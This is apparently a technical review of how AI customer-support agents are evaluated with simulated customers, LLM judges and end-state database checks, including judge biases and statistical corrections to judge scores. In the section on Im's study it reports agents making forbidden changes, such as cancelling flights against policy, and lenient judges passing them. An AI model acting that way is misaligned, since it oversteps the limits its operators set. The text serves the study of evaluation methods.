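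Many of the simulated user's errors are omissions. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025) tested agents that search hospital records. When simulator errors forced a rerun, the simulated user had left out a required detail in 41.8% of cases and ended the conversation too early in 19.5%. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), a judge labelled the simulated user's departures from its goal in failed conversations. With the standard simulator, half of these departures involved skipping a step, doing tasks out of order or switching to a fallback too soon.

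A fair check has to cover successful conversations as well as failed ones. Checking only the failures misses errors that help the agent, such as when the simulated customer volunteers the correct order number.

A developer who finds spoiled conversations can run them again. Bogavelli and colleagues check the simulated customer before scoring the agent and automatically replace any conversation that fails the check. Across four agents, they reran 12.0% of trials, almost always because the customer had strayed from its instructions. Rerunning keeps the number of conversations per scenario the same, but it may favour easy conversations. A confusing agent makes conversations longer, which gives the customer more chances to make a mistake, and the replacement may be shorter. Reporting the rerun rate for each agent would make this bias easier to spot.

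Kantharuban and Mueller instead scored the conversations first, then removed failures caused by the customer or the test software. This raised the agent's success rate from 61% to 75% with people and from 70% to 81% with GPT-5.4 Mini playing the customer, which narrowed the gap between them from 9 points to 6. The gap between people and Llama 3.1 8B stayed at about 21 points, so the mistakes blamed on the customer don't explain that simulator's inaccuracy. Because this method discards only failures, the score can't go down, and successes that the customer made too easy still count.

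Assigning blame also requires judgement. Among failures with human customers, Kantharuban and Mueller blamed the customer for 21%, whereas Seshadri and colleagues blamed the customer alone for 62%. Kantharuban and Mueller used conversations from the Carnegie Mellon study, which had already screened out many people who didn't follow their scenario, and the two groups also used different agents. But some cases are ambiguous under any rules, such as when an agent asks two questions at once and the customer answers only one.

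### Judges compared with end-state checks

Im's study compares judges directly with end-state checks. Two agents, based on GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, attempted 90 shop and airline tasks from τ²-bench many times, with and without extra safety checks. Im scored all 2,160 conversations in four ways:

- the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database and the required actions with stored answers
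- GPT-4.1 mini as a judge
- the same judge with the policy in its prompt
- a simple rule that needs one stored fact per task, namely whether the agent should change the database at all

The rule fails a conversation if the agent makes a change when it should make none, or makes none when it should make one.

When the judge without the policy graded the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of conversations. Its leniency explains much of both results. Based on Im's counts, the judge passed about 96% of all conversations, including 929 of the 1,007 that the benchmark failed. A program that passed everything would have agreed with the benchmark 53% of the time. If the judge had passed a random 96% of conversations on each reading, its verdicts would still have matched about 92% of the time. High self-agreement is therefore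 weak evidence that a judge grades well.

The error could have been in the benchmark, so Im and the colleague labelled their 120 conversations without seeing any automatic verdict. Their labels for whether the agent had handled the request correctly matched the benchmark's in an estimated 82% of conversations, the simple rule's in 77% and the judge's in 58%. Passing every conversation would have matched their labels in 57%.

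The labelled set included 11 conversations in which the agent made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a flight against policy. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. Im then repeated the grading with uncut transcripts and added two stronger judges. The table also shows how often each method failed the 55 conversations that the annotators considered entirely correct.

| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
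|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |

The policy made little difference to the weaker judges. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change, but only by failing most of the good conversations too.

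Eleven cases are enough to show that the weaker judges are unsafe as the only protection against forbidden changes. If the cases were independent, a judge that missed all 11 would probably miss at least 72% of such cases (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). For GPT-5.6 Sol, which missed 6, the interval runs from about 23% to 83%. The real uncertainty is larger because each task appears 24 times in the full data, so some of the 11 may be repeats of the same task. The larger data set shows the same pattern for GPT-4.1 mini, which passed about 88% of the conversations that both the benchmark and the simple rule failed.

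Im's definition of a forbidden change guaranteed the rule's perfect score. Im counted a change as forbidden if the benchmark expected no change, the agent made one, and the annotators considered the decision wrong. The rule flags every conversation that meets the first two conditions, so it couldn't have missed any of the 11.

The annotators found 53 conversations in which the agent made a wrong decision about changing the database, and these make a fairer test. The benchmark's scoring caught 40 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, the simple rule caught 24 and GPT-4.1 mini caught only 6. In most of the conversations the rule missed, the agent needed to change the database but made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time. For example, the third customer's scenario calls for a refund, so the rule would pass an agent that refunded a stranger's shoes.

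All of Im's judges came from one company and answered a general question about success. A scenario-specific item, such as "the agent should refuse this cancellation", would give a judge the same fact that the rule uses. The study didn't test how much that would help.

### Errors in the answer key

Im's labels also show errors in the benchmark's scoring. In an estimated 11% of all conversations, the benchmark failed an agent that the annotators thought had handled the request correctly. These cases make up roughly a quarter of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failed.

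In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited ten benchmarks and found a different problem in τ-bench. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible and the database should stay unchanged. An agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks and scores 38% overall, which is higher than the 35% reached by an agent based on GPT-4o. Im's simple rule has the same weakness. In a few other tasks, the program only searches the agent's messages for certain text, so an agent that recites the whole database passes.

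The audit's checklist requires the stored answer to allow every acceptable final state. Zhu and colleagues gave τ-bench credit for meeting this requirement and for having correct answers, noting that its creators had verified the answers by hand. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues later read the transcripts and found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks (*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, 2026). Nine stored answers conflicted with the written policy, for instance by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight tasks had ambiguous instructions, so an agent could fail with a reasonable solution. One of these didn't specify a payment method. The other eight had database or grading errors.

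When Kirgis and colleagues dropped the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks solved five times out of five across 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. That implies an average of under 2% on the dropped half. They had started by looking for tasks that nearly every agent failed, so they may have removed some that were hard but not faulty. But an Amazon team that checked the tasks separately reached the same conclusion on 41 of the 50 tasks.

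LLM judges helped find these faults. The researchers gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the policy, the stored answer and a failed transcript, and asked whether the agent or the task was at fault. The two models flagged 23 and 24 of the 25 faulty tasks, but also 12 and 9 that the researchers considered sound. A judge can therefore produce a useful list of possibly faulty tasks, but a person still has to check them. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since corrected many of the expected actions, and Princeton offers a cleaned set of 26 airline tasks.

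An end-state check can't grade an explanation, even with a perfect answer key. If the shop's agent issues the right refund but misstates the fee, the check will pass even though the customer was misinformed. This is one reason participants in the Carnegie Mellon study often disagreed with the end-state check. Bogavelli and colleagues pair their database check with one judge that looks for such misstatements and others that rate whether the agent made progress and kept its answers short. When a judge and an end-state check disagree about the same requirement, the developer should read the transcript, since either can be wrong.

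### Using the customer's behaviour instead

A developer could also use the simulated user's actions as the signal, instead of a model's ratings. Turnbull (2026), in *Prefer synthetic traffic over LLM-as-a-judge*, proposes this for search engines. Developers often have a judge rate how relevant each result is, but those ratings ignore how the page displays the results. In Turnbull's test, simulated customers used a copy of a cinema's menu search, typing queries, scrolling and clicking on what they wanted. A program recorded everything they did, including how many results a customer saw before clicking on one.

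In the shoe shop, the equivalent would be counting how often customers repeat themselves, how many messages they need and whether they give up. These measures need no rubric, but they depend entirely on the simulated customer behaving like a real one. Turnbull told the simulated customers to keep searching until they found something they liked, and an overly patient customer would make the shop's agent look good on these measures too. Turnbull doesn't propose the method as a replacement for data from people.

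## Where judges go wrong

A judge is consistent if it returns the same verdict each time it grades the same material, and accurate if the verdict is right. Suppose the shoe shop compares an old and a new version of its agent on ten requests, and the new version gives the better reply to five. If the new version's reply always comes first, a judge that always picks the first reply will give it all ten wins, and five of those verdicts will be wrong. Rerunning the judge produces the same ten verdicts, so it can't reveal the fault. The developer can find it by swapping the order of the replies, because the old version then wins all ten.

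A judge can give consistent verdicts and still often be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, June 2026) tested 21 judges from nine companies on pairs of answers. The most repeatable judge, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 for agreement with itself across repeated runs of MT-Bench, where 1 is perfect. Yet swapping the order of the two answers changed 19% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. It picked the correct JudgeBench answer only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

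A judge's accuracy also varies with the material it grades. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels record people's preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) compared Qwen3 judges of different sizes. Moving from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately difficult pairs, but made no real difference on PandaLM, a broader set (78% and 77%). A public test score is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge will grade refund conversations.

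### Order and length in three audits

Researchers test for order bias by swapping two answers and counting the verdicts that change. They usually test for length bias by padding one answer with words that add no information. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff ran both tests in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026) on five LLM judges from 2026, two from 2024 and eight decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Their results seem to contradict the two earlier audits.

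| Audit | Judges | Swapping the answers | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 21 models, the newest from March 2026 | Changed 4–19% of MT-Bench verdicts | Correlation between length and verdict below 0.011 for every judge |
| July | Four Qwen3 and four MiniMax models | Changed 32% of LLMBar verdicts for the smallest Qwen3 and 12–15% for MiniMax | Padding score of 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 and about 0.13 for MiniMax |
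| October | Five LLM judges from 2026 | Changed 1–6% of verdicts beyond chance | Padding the better answer changed 10–19% of verdicts beyond chance |

MiniMax M2.7 was tested in both the June and July audits, with similar results. Yang and colleagues found that swapping the answers changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar, and Norman and colleagues found 18.1% on MT-Bench and 15.6% on JudgeBench. The audits appear to differ because the June audit's main order-bias score measures only a net lean towards one position. If half of the changed verdicts favour the first answer and half the second, the score is close to zero. MiniMax M2.7 scored only 0.020, although nearly a fifth of its verdicts depended on the order of the answers.

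Many of those changes have nothing to do with order, because a judge also changes some verdicts when it gets exactly the same prompt again. Lukassen and colleagues subtract these:

excess = share of verdicts changed after the swap − share changed on an exact repeat

For Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B, this is 15% − 9%, or 6 points. Both judges changed about as many verdicts after a swap as MiniMax M2.7 did in July, but most of those changes were random. The June data allow a rough version of the same correction for MiniMax M2.7. In three identical runs on MT-Bench, it differed from its majority verdict 5.7% of the time, which implies that any two runs differed on about 11% of the pairs. Order would account for roughly 7 of the 18 points.

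The choice of models and tasks explains much of the rest. Among the older judges in the October audit, GPT-4o had an excess of 21 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo had 37. Weaker judges, at least, also change more verdicts when the pairs are harder. For example, Llama 3.3 70B changed 8% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 25% on JudgeBench. Order alone probably changes a few percent of a strong current judge's verdicts.

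The audits' findings on length differ because they measured different things. Norman and colleagues left the answers unchanged and checked whether the judges tended to prefer the longer one. Lukassen and colleagues used answers that GPT-4-Turbo had padded with redundant phrases. In the shoe shop, "You can return them within 30 days" might become "You can return them within 30 days, which is to say that 30 days is the period for returns."

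The 2026 judges were biased against padding. Padding the better answer lowered their median accuracy from 97% to 85%, while padding the worse answer hardly changed it. "Length bias" usually means the opposite, a preference for longer answers. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo clearly showed that preference, and its accuracy fell from 86% to 72% when the worse answer was padded.

It is debatable whether disliking padding is a fault. The judges had instructions to ignore length, but both answers in each pair were correct and differed mainly in clarity, which padding reduces. The near-zero correlation from June doesn't rule out a dislike of padding, or any other effect of length. In ordinary answers, some of the extra length is useful detail and some is repetition, so a judge that rewards the detail and penalises the repetition may show no overall preference for longer or shorter answers.

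In all these tests, judges compare pairs of answers. Order bias can affect the shoe shop's comparison of two versions of its agent, but not a pass-or-fail verdict on one conversation. Padding and tone could still affect that verdict, but the October audit didn't test judges on single answers.

### Citations, tone and popular opinion

A judge may also rate an answer higher because it sounds authoritative. To test this, Lukassen and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo add an invented source to an answer, either a book, a web address or a quotation from a famous person. If citing a source sways a judge, adding one to the worse answer should make the judge less accurate.

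GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved this way, but the newer judges penalized answers with invented sources. The median accuracy of the 2026 judges rose from 67% to 89% when the worse answer had an invented source, and fell to 31% when the better answer had one. The judges were evidently reacting to the source instead of comparing the answers. The penalty may have been justified, since one of the invented quotations has Nelson Mandela discussing the last step in the life of a young bird. The test would need real citations to show whether judges penalize those too.

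Other appeals to authority had little effect. The researchers told the judges that between 60% and 90% of people preferred the worse answer, or labelled that answer with the name of a stronger model. Each tactic changed only 1 to 6% of the 2026 judges' verdicts beyond what chance would explain.

Emotional tone had the largest effect. When GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the judges' median accuracy fell from 97% to 30%. Some of the rewrites deserved to lose, such as an angry maths answer that opens with a question about having to spell things out, which a customer would also dislike. The cheerful versions are more relevant to a shop, because many support agents write that way. The judges typically kept only 56% of their verdicts when the better answer became cheerful. The rewriting may also have made answers less clear, so the test can't separate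 a dislike of the tone from a fair judgement of the writing. The test also didn't include a merely confident tone, such as an agent's firm assurance that a refund has gone through.

### Preference for related models

A judge may favour its own answers or those of other models in the same family. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 points higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 about 25 points higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and the researchers had too little data to reach a conclusion. None of the three 2026 audits measured this preference, so they can't show whether it has faded as order bias has.

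It is harder to test than order or length, because a judge that prefers its own family's answers may be right to. One solution is to have two judges from different families grade the same conversations by two agents, one from each family. Suppose judge A passes 82% of agent A's conversations and 74% of agent B's, while judge B passes 75% and 77%. The combined preference is

(82 − 74) − (75 − 77) = 10 points

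If one agent is better, both judges' scores should reflect it, so the subtraction removes that difference. It also removes any general leniency, which raises a judge's scores for both agents. The remaining 10 points show that the judges favour their own families, but not how much each judge contributes. To measure that, the developer needs human verdicts on the same conversations.

A judge can show such a preference without recognising its own writing. If the judge and the agent both wrongly treat opened boxes as non-returnable, the judge will pass the agent when it refuses such a return. A judge from another model family might not make the same mistake.

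### Rewording the judge's instructions

*JudgeSense* had already found that judges are less consistent when a developer rewords their instructions. In October, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) studied this on a larger scale in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took established judge instructions and had a language model write four alternatives to each. In one alternative, for example, the judge has to decide whether a response is "clear and easy to comprehend" instead of "understandable". People reviewed the new versions, and three raters scored how far each pair of instructions called for the same evaluation. The average score was 76 out of 100.

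The study covers 33 combinations of dataset and grading task, each with five judges and five wordings, for a total of 825 conditions. It measures agreement mainly with Fleiss' κ, a form of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts, where 1 again means perfect agreement. The paper reports several κ values that are easy to mix up.

| What varied | Graders | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with temperature near zero | Language models | 0.89 |
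| Nothing, with temperature at 0.7 | Language models | 0.39 |
| The wording, with temperature near zero | Language models, each compared with itself | 0.40 |
| The wording and the person | Ten human annotators | 0.80 |

The fair comparison for the effect of wording is between 0.89 and 0.40. The paper's headline claim is a fall from 0.89 to 0.24, but the paper never defines the 0.24 figure. That figure lies between the averages reported for yes-or-no tasks (0.21) and rating scales (0.28), and may include disagreement between the five models as well as between wordings.

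The 0.80 for people also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers rescaled the human figures to run from 0 to 1. If the original scale ran from −1 to 1, then 0.80 corresponds to an ordinary κ of 0.60. People would still be more consistent than the models, even though their figure includes disagreement between different people. Subasic and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which rewording the guidelines lowered agreement between human annotators by about 0.09 and 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the models here. The gap is wide, although the sizes aren't strictly comparable because those studies used other tasks.

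A low κ doesn't always mean that many verdicts changed. On yes-or-no questions, the original wording gave the same verdict as the majority of wordings 94.7% of the time. κ can still be low because it corrects for chance agreement, which is high when nearly every answer is "yes". Ratings on a scale varied more with the wording. In 41% of cases, no rating won a majority of the five wordings, and the original wording matched a majority rating in only 44%. Fleiss' κ also normally counts a 7 and an 8 as complete disagreement, so it overstates disagreement on a ten-point scale.

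Agreement was highest, at 0.69, when the judge checked an answer against supplied evidence, and was 0.26 when it answered the broad question of whether a chatbot's reply was good. These results support using the narrow yes-or-no items in the shoe shop's rubric rather than a general rating of helpfulness.

Subasic and colleagues ranked four tested models under each wording. The order never changed on one set of chatbot conversations, but on a set of factual questions, 43% of the models' positions changed between wordings. The ranking used only 100 answers per task, and if the four models were almost equally good at the factual questions, small changes in the verdicts could have reordered them. A developer can't solve the problem by searching for the right wording, because no single wording was best across the three datasets that had human scores, and the original wording's correlation with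 those scores was never more than 0.02 below the best alternative's.

This is a problem when testing an agent's sensitivity to wording, because the judge is sensitive to wording too. Suppose the shoe shop rewords a customer's request five ways and the agent's score ranges from 70% to 80%. If the judge's instructions stayed fixed, changes in them can't have caused the spread, but another equally reasonable set of instructions might have given a range of 74% to 77%. The five judges in the study were well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer judges may be steadier, and a developer can check by having the judge rescore stored transcripts with two or three versions of its instructions.

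### Why a panel helps less than expected

Taking a majority vote of five judges helps less when the judges tend to make the same mistakes. If each judge were right 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But a confusing transcript that misleads one judge will probably mislead the others too.

Yang and colleagues measured this by asking the same judge several times, at a temperature of 0.7 so that its verdicts could vary. They calculated an error correlation, ρ, which is 0 when mistakes are independent and 1 when the verdicts are always all right or all wrong. On LLMBar, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax judges.

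To predict a panel's accuracy from ρ, they assume that each item has its own chance q of a correct verdict. An easy item might have a q of 0.99 and a misleading one 0.05. These chances follow a beta distribution with parameters

a = p(1/ρ − 1) and b = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1)

where p is the accuracy of a single judge. As ρ rises, more items have a q close to 0 or 1, and extra votes on those items change nothing. With p at 80% and ρ at 0.7, five votes give an accuracy of about 81% instead of 94%. The formula fits the data well. On LLMBar, its typical error was 0.8 percentage points, while the prediction for independent votes was off by 7.8 points.

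Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on LLMBar rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This judge started out worse than guessing, so independent votes would have lowered its accuracy. The example shows that repeated votes change little, but it doesn't show how much they could help a good judge.

Panels of different models were also less accurate than they would have been if their mistakes were independent, although Yang and colleagues don't report by how much. The October audit suggests why. Lukassen and colleagues paired different 2026 judges and checked whether irrelevant changes, such as padding or a new tone, affected both judges on the same prompts. When one judge changed its verdict, the other did so 30% of the time, compared with 10% when the first kept its verdict. For changes in tone, the figures were 81% and 10%. The five judges came from four companies, so using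 judges from different companies doesn't make their mistakes independent.

A panel is better at correcting the differences in strictness that *CyclicJudge* measured, because an average depends less on any one judge. But if all the judges accept the same false statement about the return policy, the average will be wrong too.

Letting judges debate before they vote probably helps less than it appears to. Yang and colleagues paired Qwen3-4B with the stronger GLM-5.1 for up to three rounds of debate, and the final verdicts were 89.7% accurate, compared with 90.0% for GLM-5.1 alone. The program also counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for the first answer, without recording how often this happened, so some of the apparent improvement during debates may come from fixing formatting errors.

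### One model as customer, agent and judge

A developer may, for convenience, use the same model as the simulated customer, the agent and the judge. Suppose the model treats every refund as going back to a bank card. As the customer, it doesn't mention having paid with a gift card. As the agent, it doesn't check, and as the judge, it passes the conversation. A real customer would have noticed that the money went to the wrong place. A different model in any one of the roles might have exposed the mistake, and an end-state check with the right payment method stored in advance would have.

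Each pair of roles creates its own risk:

- If one model plays the customer and the agent, the customer may write in exactly the style the agent handles best, and offer the facts that the agent would otherwise forget to request.
- If it plays the agent and the judge, it may grade its own mistakes as correct.
- If it plays the customer and the judge, it may accept an unrealistically patient customer as normal.

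None of the studies described so far varied all three roles together, so the combined effect is unknown. Two of them offer some evidence on using the same or a related model as customer and agent. Seshadri and colleagues compared four simulated customers, and their GPT-4o agent did neither best nor worst when GPT-4o also played the customer, so sharing a model gave no obvious advantage. In the Carnegie Mellon study, the agent ran on GPT-5.2, and the closely related GPT-5.1 had a larger calibration error as the customer than the older GPT-4o did. Neither study was designed to test shared models, and differences in how well each model plays a customer could explain both results.

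The evidence on agents and judges has a similar gap. Im found that GPT-4.1 judges missed most of the forbidden changes made by agents from the same family, but no judge from another company graded those conversations, so the misses may have come from a shared blind spot or from general leniency. GPT-5.1's overly generous survey answers in the Carnegie Mellon study could have the same two explanations, because the agent was again a related model.

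A direct test would try two model families in every role, which makes eight combinations. The developer would have people grade a sample from each and check whether the judge's errors grow when roles share a family. Until someone does this, using a different family for the judge is a sensible precaution, but judges from different companies make some of the same errors, which suggests that it will remove only some of the shared errors.

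### What the remedies gain and cost

Each remedy works on a particular fault, and the evidence for some is thin.

| Fault | Remedy | Measured gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for one position | Grade both orders and combine the results | Accuracy changed by −0.2 to +3.8 points for decision models | Twice the calls |
| Sensitivity to the judge's instructions | Average the ratings from five wordings | Correlation with human scores rose by 0.05 to 0.12 | Five times the calls |
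| Not knowing the correct answer | Supply a reference answer | GPT-4's grading failures on maths fell from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20 | One reference per scenario |
| One judge's leniency or family preference | Average over judges from different families | Smaller than independent errors would give, exact size not reported | One call per judge |

Grading each pair in both orders works because each answer appears once in each position. Lukassen and colleagues measured the gain only for decision models, whose probabilities they could average. With an ordinary LLM judge, the developer can call conflicting verdicts a tie. The extra cost is small in absolute terms. In the October audit, 1,000 judgments by the 2026 LLM judges cost between $0.31 and $7.28. But a full support conversation would usually cost more to grade than a pair of short answers.

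The gain from using five wordings depends on how the developer combines the ratings. Averaging them raised the correlation with human scores on all three datasets that Subasic and colleagues could check, from 0.42 to 0.54 on one. Taking the most common rating did worse than the original wording alone on the other two. Keeping only the items on which most wordings agreed gave the highest correlations, up to 0.63, but discards the difficult cases. The researchers didn't compare five wordings with five runs of a single wording at a higher temperature, so some of the gain may come from repetition.

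A small model trained to predict which verdicts needed more prompt wordings reduced the number of calls to about two per item. This recovered 86% of the decisions that all five wordings would have given. But the training took about 370,000 examples, far more than a shop would have, so rerunning only a sample of the transcripts with different wordings would be more practical.

The result for reference answers comes from a 2023 test by Zheng and colleagues with only ten maths questions, and a current judge can solve most school maths without help. A reference answer is more likely to help with facts that no model could work out, such as what a customer paid or whether an order qualifies for a refund. A reference answer can also add errors if the developer gets the expected outcome wrong.

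Before adopting any of these, a developer can find out which faults the judge has. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) makes test pairs by taking a good answer and damaging a copy, such as by changing a number, cutting off the end or repeating sentences. The original is known to be better, so nobody has to label the pair. Showing each pair in both orders tests for order bias, and the copies with repeated sentences test whether the judge rewards length. With ten good answers, five kinds of damage, two levels of severity and two orders, this takes 200 judgments.

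The method also works on an agent's actions. The shop could take a transcript of a correct refund, change the order number in the log and check whether the judge now fails it. It should do this in every language its customers use. In KC's small trial, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model saw each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and gave the same verdict both times for 63% of the English pairs but only 48% of the Swahili ones. These deliberate errors are cruder than most real ones, so a judge that catches every wrong order number may still miss a misleading explanation of the return policy.

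## From individual verdicts to an overall score

The simplest score for the shoe shop's agent is the share of conversations that the judge passes. It is usually wrong, because the judge fails some good conversations, which lowers the score, and passes some bad ones, which raises it. A developer who knows how often each mistake happens can calculate the true success rate from the score.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

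Let t be the share of conversations that are really good. The judge's sensitivity, a, is the share of good conversations it passes, and its specificity, b, is the share of bad conversations it fails. The judge passes good conversations at the rate a and bad ones at the rate 1 − b, so the share it passes overall is

p = t × a + (1 − t) × (1 − b)

Solving for t gives

t = (p + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

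Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges. The values of a and b come from the judge's verdicts on a human-labelled sample.

Suppose the agent succeeds with 80% of customers who write tidy messages, and the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. The judge passes 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10, or 78%, of these cases. The formula corrects this to (0.78 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.68 / 0.85, or 80%.

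The raw score is too low here because the agent is good, so the judge wrongly fails more good conversations than it wrongly passes bad ones. With a poor agent, the score would be too high. For this judge, the two errors cancel only when the true rate is (1 − b) / (2 − a − b), or 67%.

The judge's mistakes also shrink the differences between agents. If a and b are the same for two agents, the raw difference is the true difference multiplied by a + b − 1. With this judge, a true 10-point improvement appears as 8.5 points. For a judge that passes everything, a + b − 1 is zero, and no formula can recover the true scores. The GPT-4.1 mini judge in Im's study came close to passing everything. If we take the benchmark's own scoring as correct, that judge passed about 98.5% of the good conversations but failed only 7.7% of the bad ones. A true 10-point improvement would have raised its score by about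 0.6 points.

### When messy messages confuse the judge

A judge may make more mistakes when customers write messy messages. Suppose the agent succeeds with 70% of these customers, and the judge's sensitivity falls to 85% and its specificity to 60%.

| | Tidy | Messy | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 80.0% | 70.0% | 10.0 |
| Raw score | 78.0% | 71.5% | 6.5 |
| Corrected with the tidy sample | 80.0% | 72.4% | 7.6 |
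| Each corrected with its own sample | 80.0% | 70.0% | 10.0 |

A developer who labels only tidy conversations would still underestimate how much messy messages hurt the agent. The error in the messy score is

[t × (a′ − a) − (1 − t) × (b′ − b)] / (a + b − 1)

where t is the true rate for messy conversations, a′ and b′ are the judge's rates on them, and a and b are its rates on tidy ones. The lower sensitivity pulls the corrected score down by 8.2 points and the lower specificity pushes it up by 10.6, so the error is only 2.4 points. It could easily be larger. If sensitivity had stayed at 95%, the judge would have passed 78.5% of the messy conversations, and the tidy sample would have corrected this to 80.6%. The drop would have disappeared.

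*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, May 2026) showed that the same problem arises when two models share one labelled sample. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The judge read their reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right option. Since the answers were known, Fiedler could compare each estimate of Gemma's lead with the true lead. The table gives the lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

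| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Both corrected with Qwen's sample | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Each corrected with its own sample | −3.7 | −0.2 |

In biology, the shared sample made a wrong result more misleading. The 95% interval ran from −49 to −19, so a developer would have been confident that the better model was worse. The judge's a + b − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Separate samples removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53, which is too wide to show which model was better.

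Fiedler recommends estimating a + b − 1 for each model before sharing a sample. If it is low, any corrected score is unreliable, and if it differs between the models, they shouldn't share a sample. Sharing can still mislead when the values are similar. In maths, they were 0.40 and 0.52, a difference that chance could explain, yet the shared sample confidently put the wrong model ahead. The check also requires labels for both models, so sharing saves less labelling. Hiding the final answer made this judge's task unusually hard, and a judge with a clear rubric and the agent's tool log should do better.

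For the shoe shop, the equivalent check is to have people label some conversations with each kind of customer. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's score, and then combining the scores. The shop could weight each group's score by how common those customers are.

### How many conversations people need to label

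With a small labelled sample, a and b are uncertain, and so is the corrected score. If the judge grades n conversations and the labelled sample contains m₁ good and m₀ bad ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + t² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)²

The first term comes from the test and the other two from the labelled sample. Dividing by the square of a + b − 1 makes the variance much larger when the judge is poor. The standard error, the typical size of the random error, is the square root of the variance, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for small samples.

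Suppose the judge grades 500 conversations of each kind and people label a random 200 of each. The standard error is 2.9 points for the tidy score and 7.7 for the messy one. The estimated drop is 10 points, give or take 16, so the shop can't be sure there was a drop. Having the judge grade more conversations would help little, because the messy score's standard error can't fall below 6.3 points without more human labels.

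It may therefore be better to ignore the judge and use the 200 labels directly. A third option is a method called PPI++, which Fiedler also tested. It starts with the human result and adjusts it using the judge:

t = h + λ(p − pₕ)

Here h is the share of the labelled conversations that people passed, pₕ is the share of the same conversations that the judge passed, and p is the share the judge passed in the whole test. If the judge passed a larger share of the labelled conversations than of the rest, the labelled ones were probably easier than average, and the formula lowers the estimate. The weight λ is smaller for a worse judge and close to zero for a useless one, which leaves the estimate close to h. The table gives the standard errors in points for 200 labels and an unlimited number of judged conversations.

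| Method | Tidy | Messy |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Correction formula | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| PPI++ | 1.6 | 2.9 |

For messy conversations, the correction formula is about half as precise as the human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% before the formula can be more precise than the human labels at any success rate. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues assessed this way was good enough on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

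PPI++ does best in both columns, but it needs labelled conversations that are representative of the test, so it is the better choice for a team that labels a fresh random sample for each test. The correction formula works even if the labelled sample has a different share of good conversations, as long as the judge's error rates are the same. In Fiedler's experiment, with the same total number of labels as the shared sample, PPI++ estimated Gemma's lead at −0.9 points in maths and +14.9 in biology. The biology estimate has the right sign but is three times too large.

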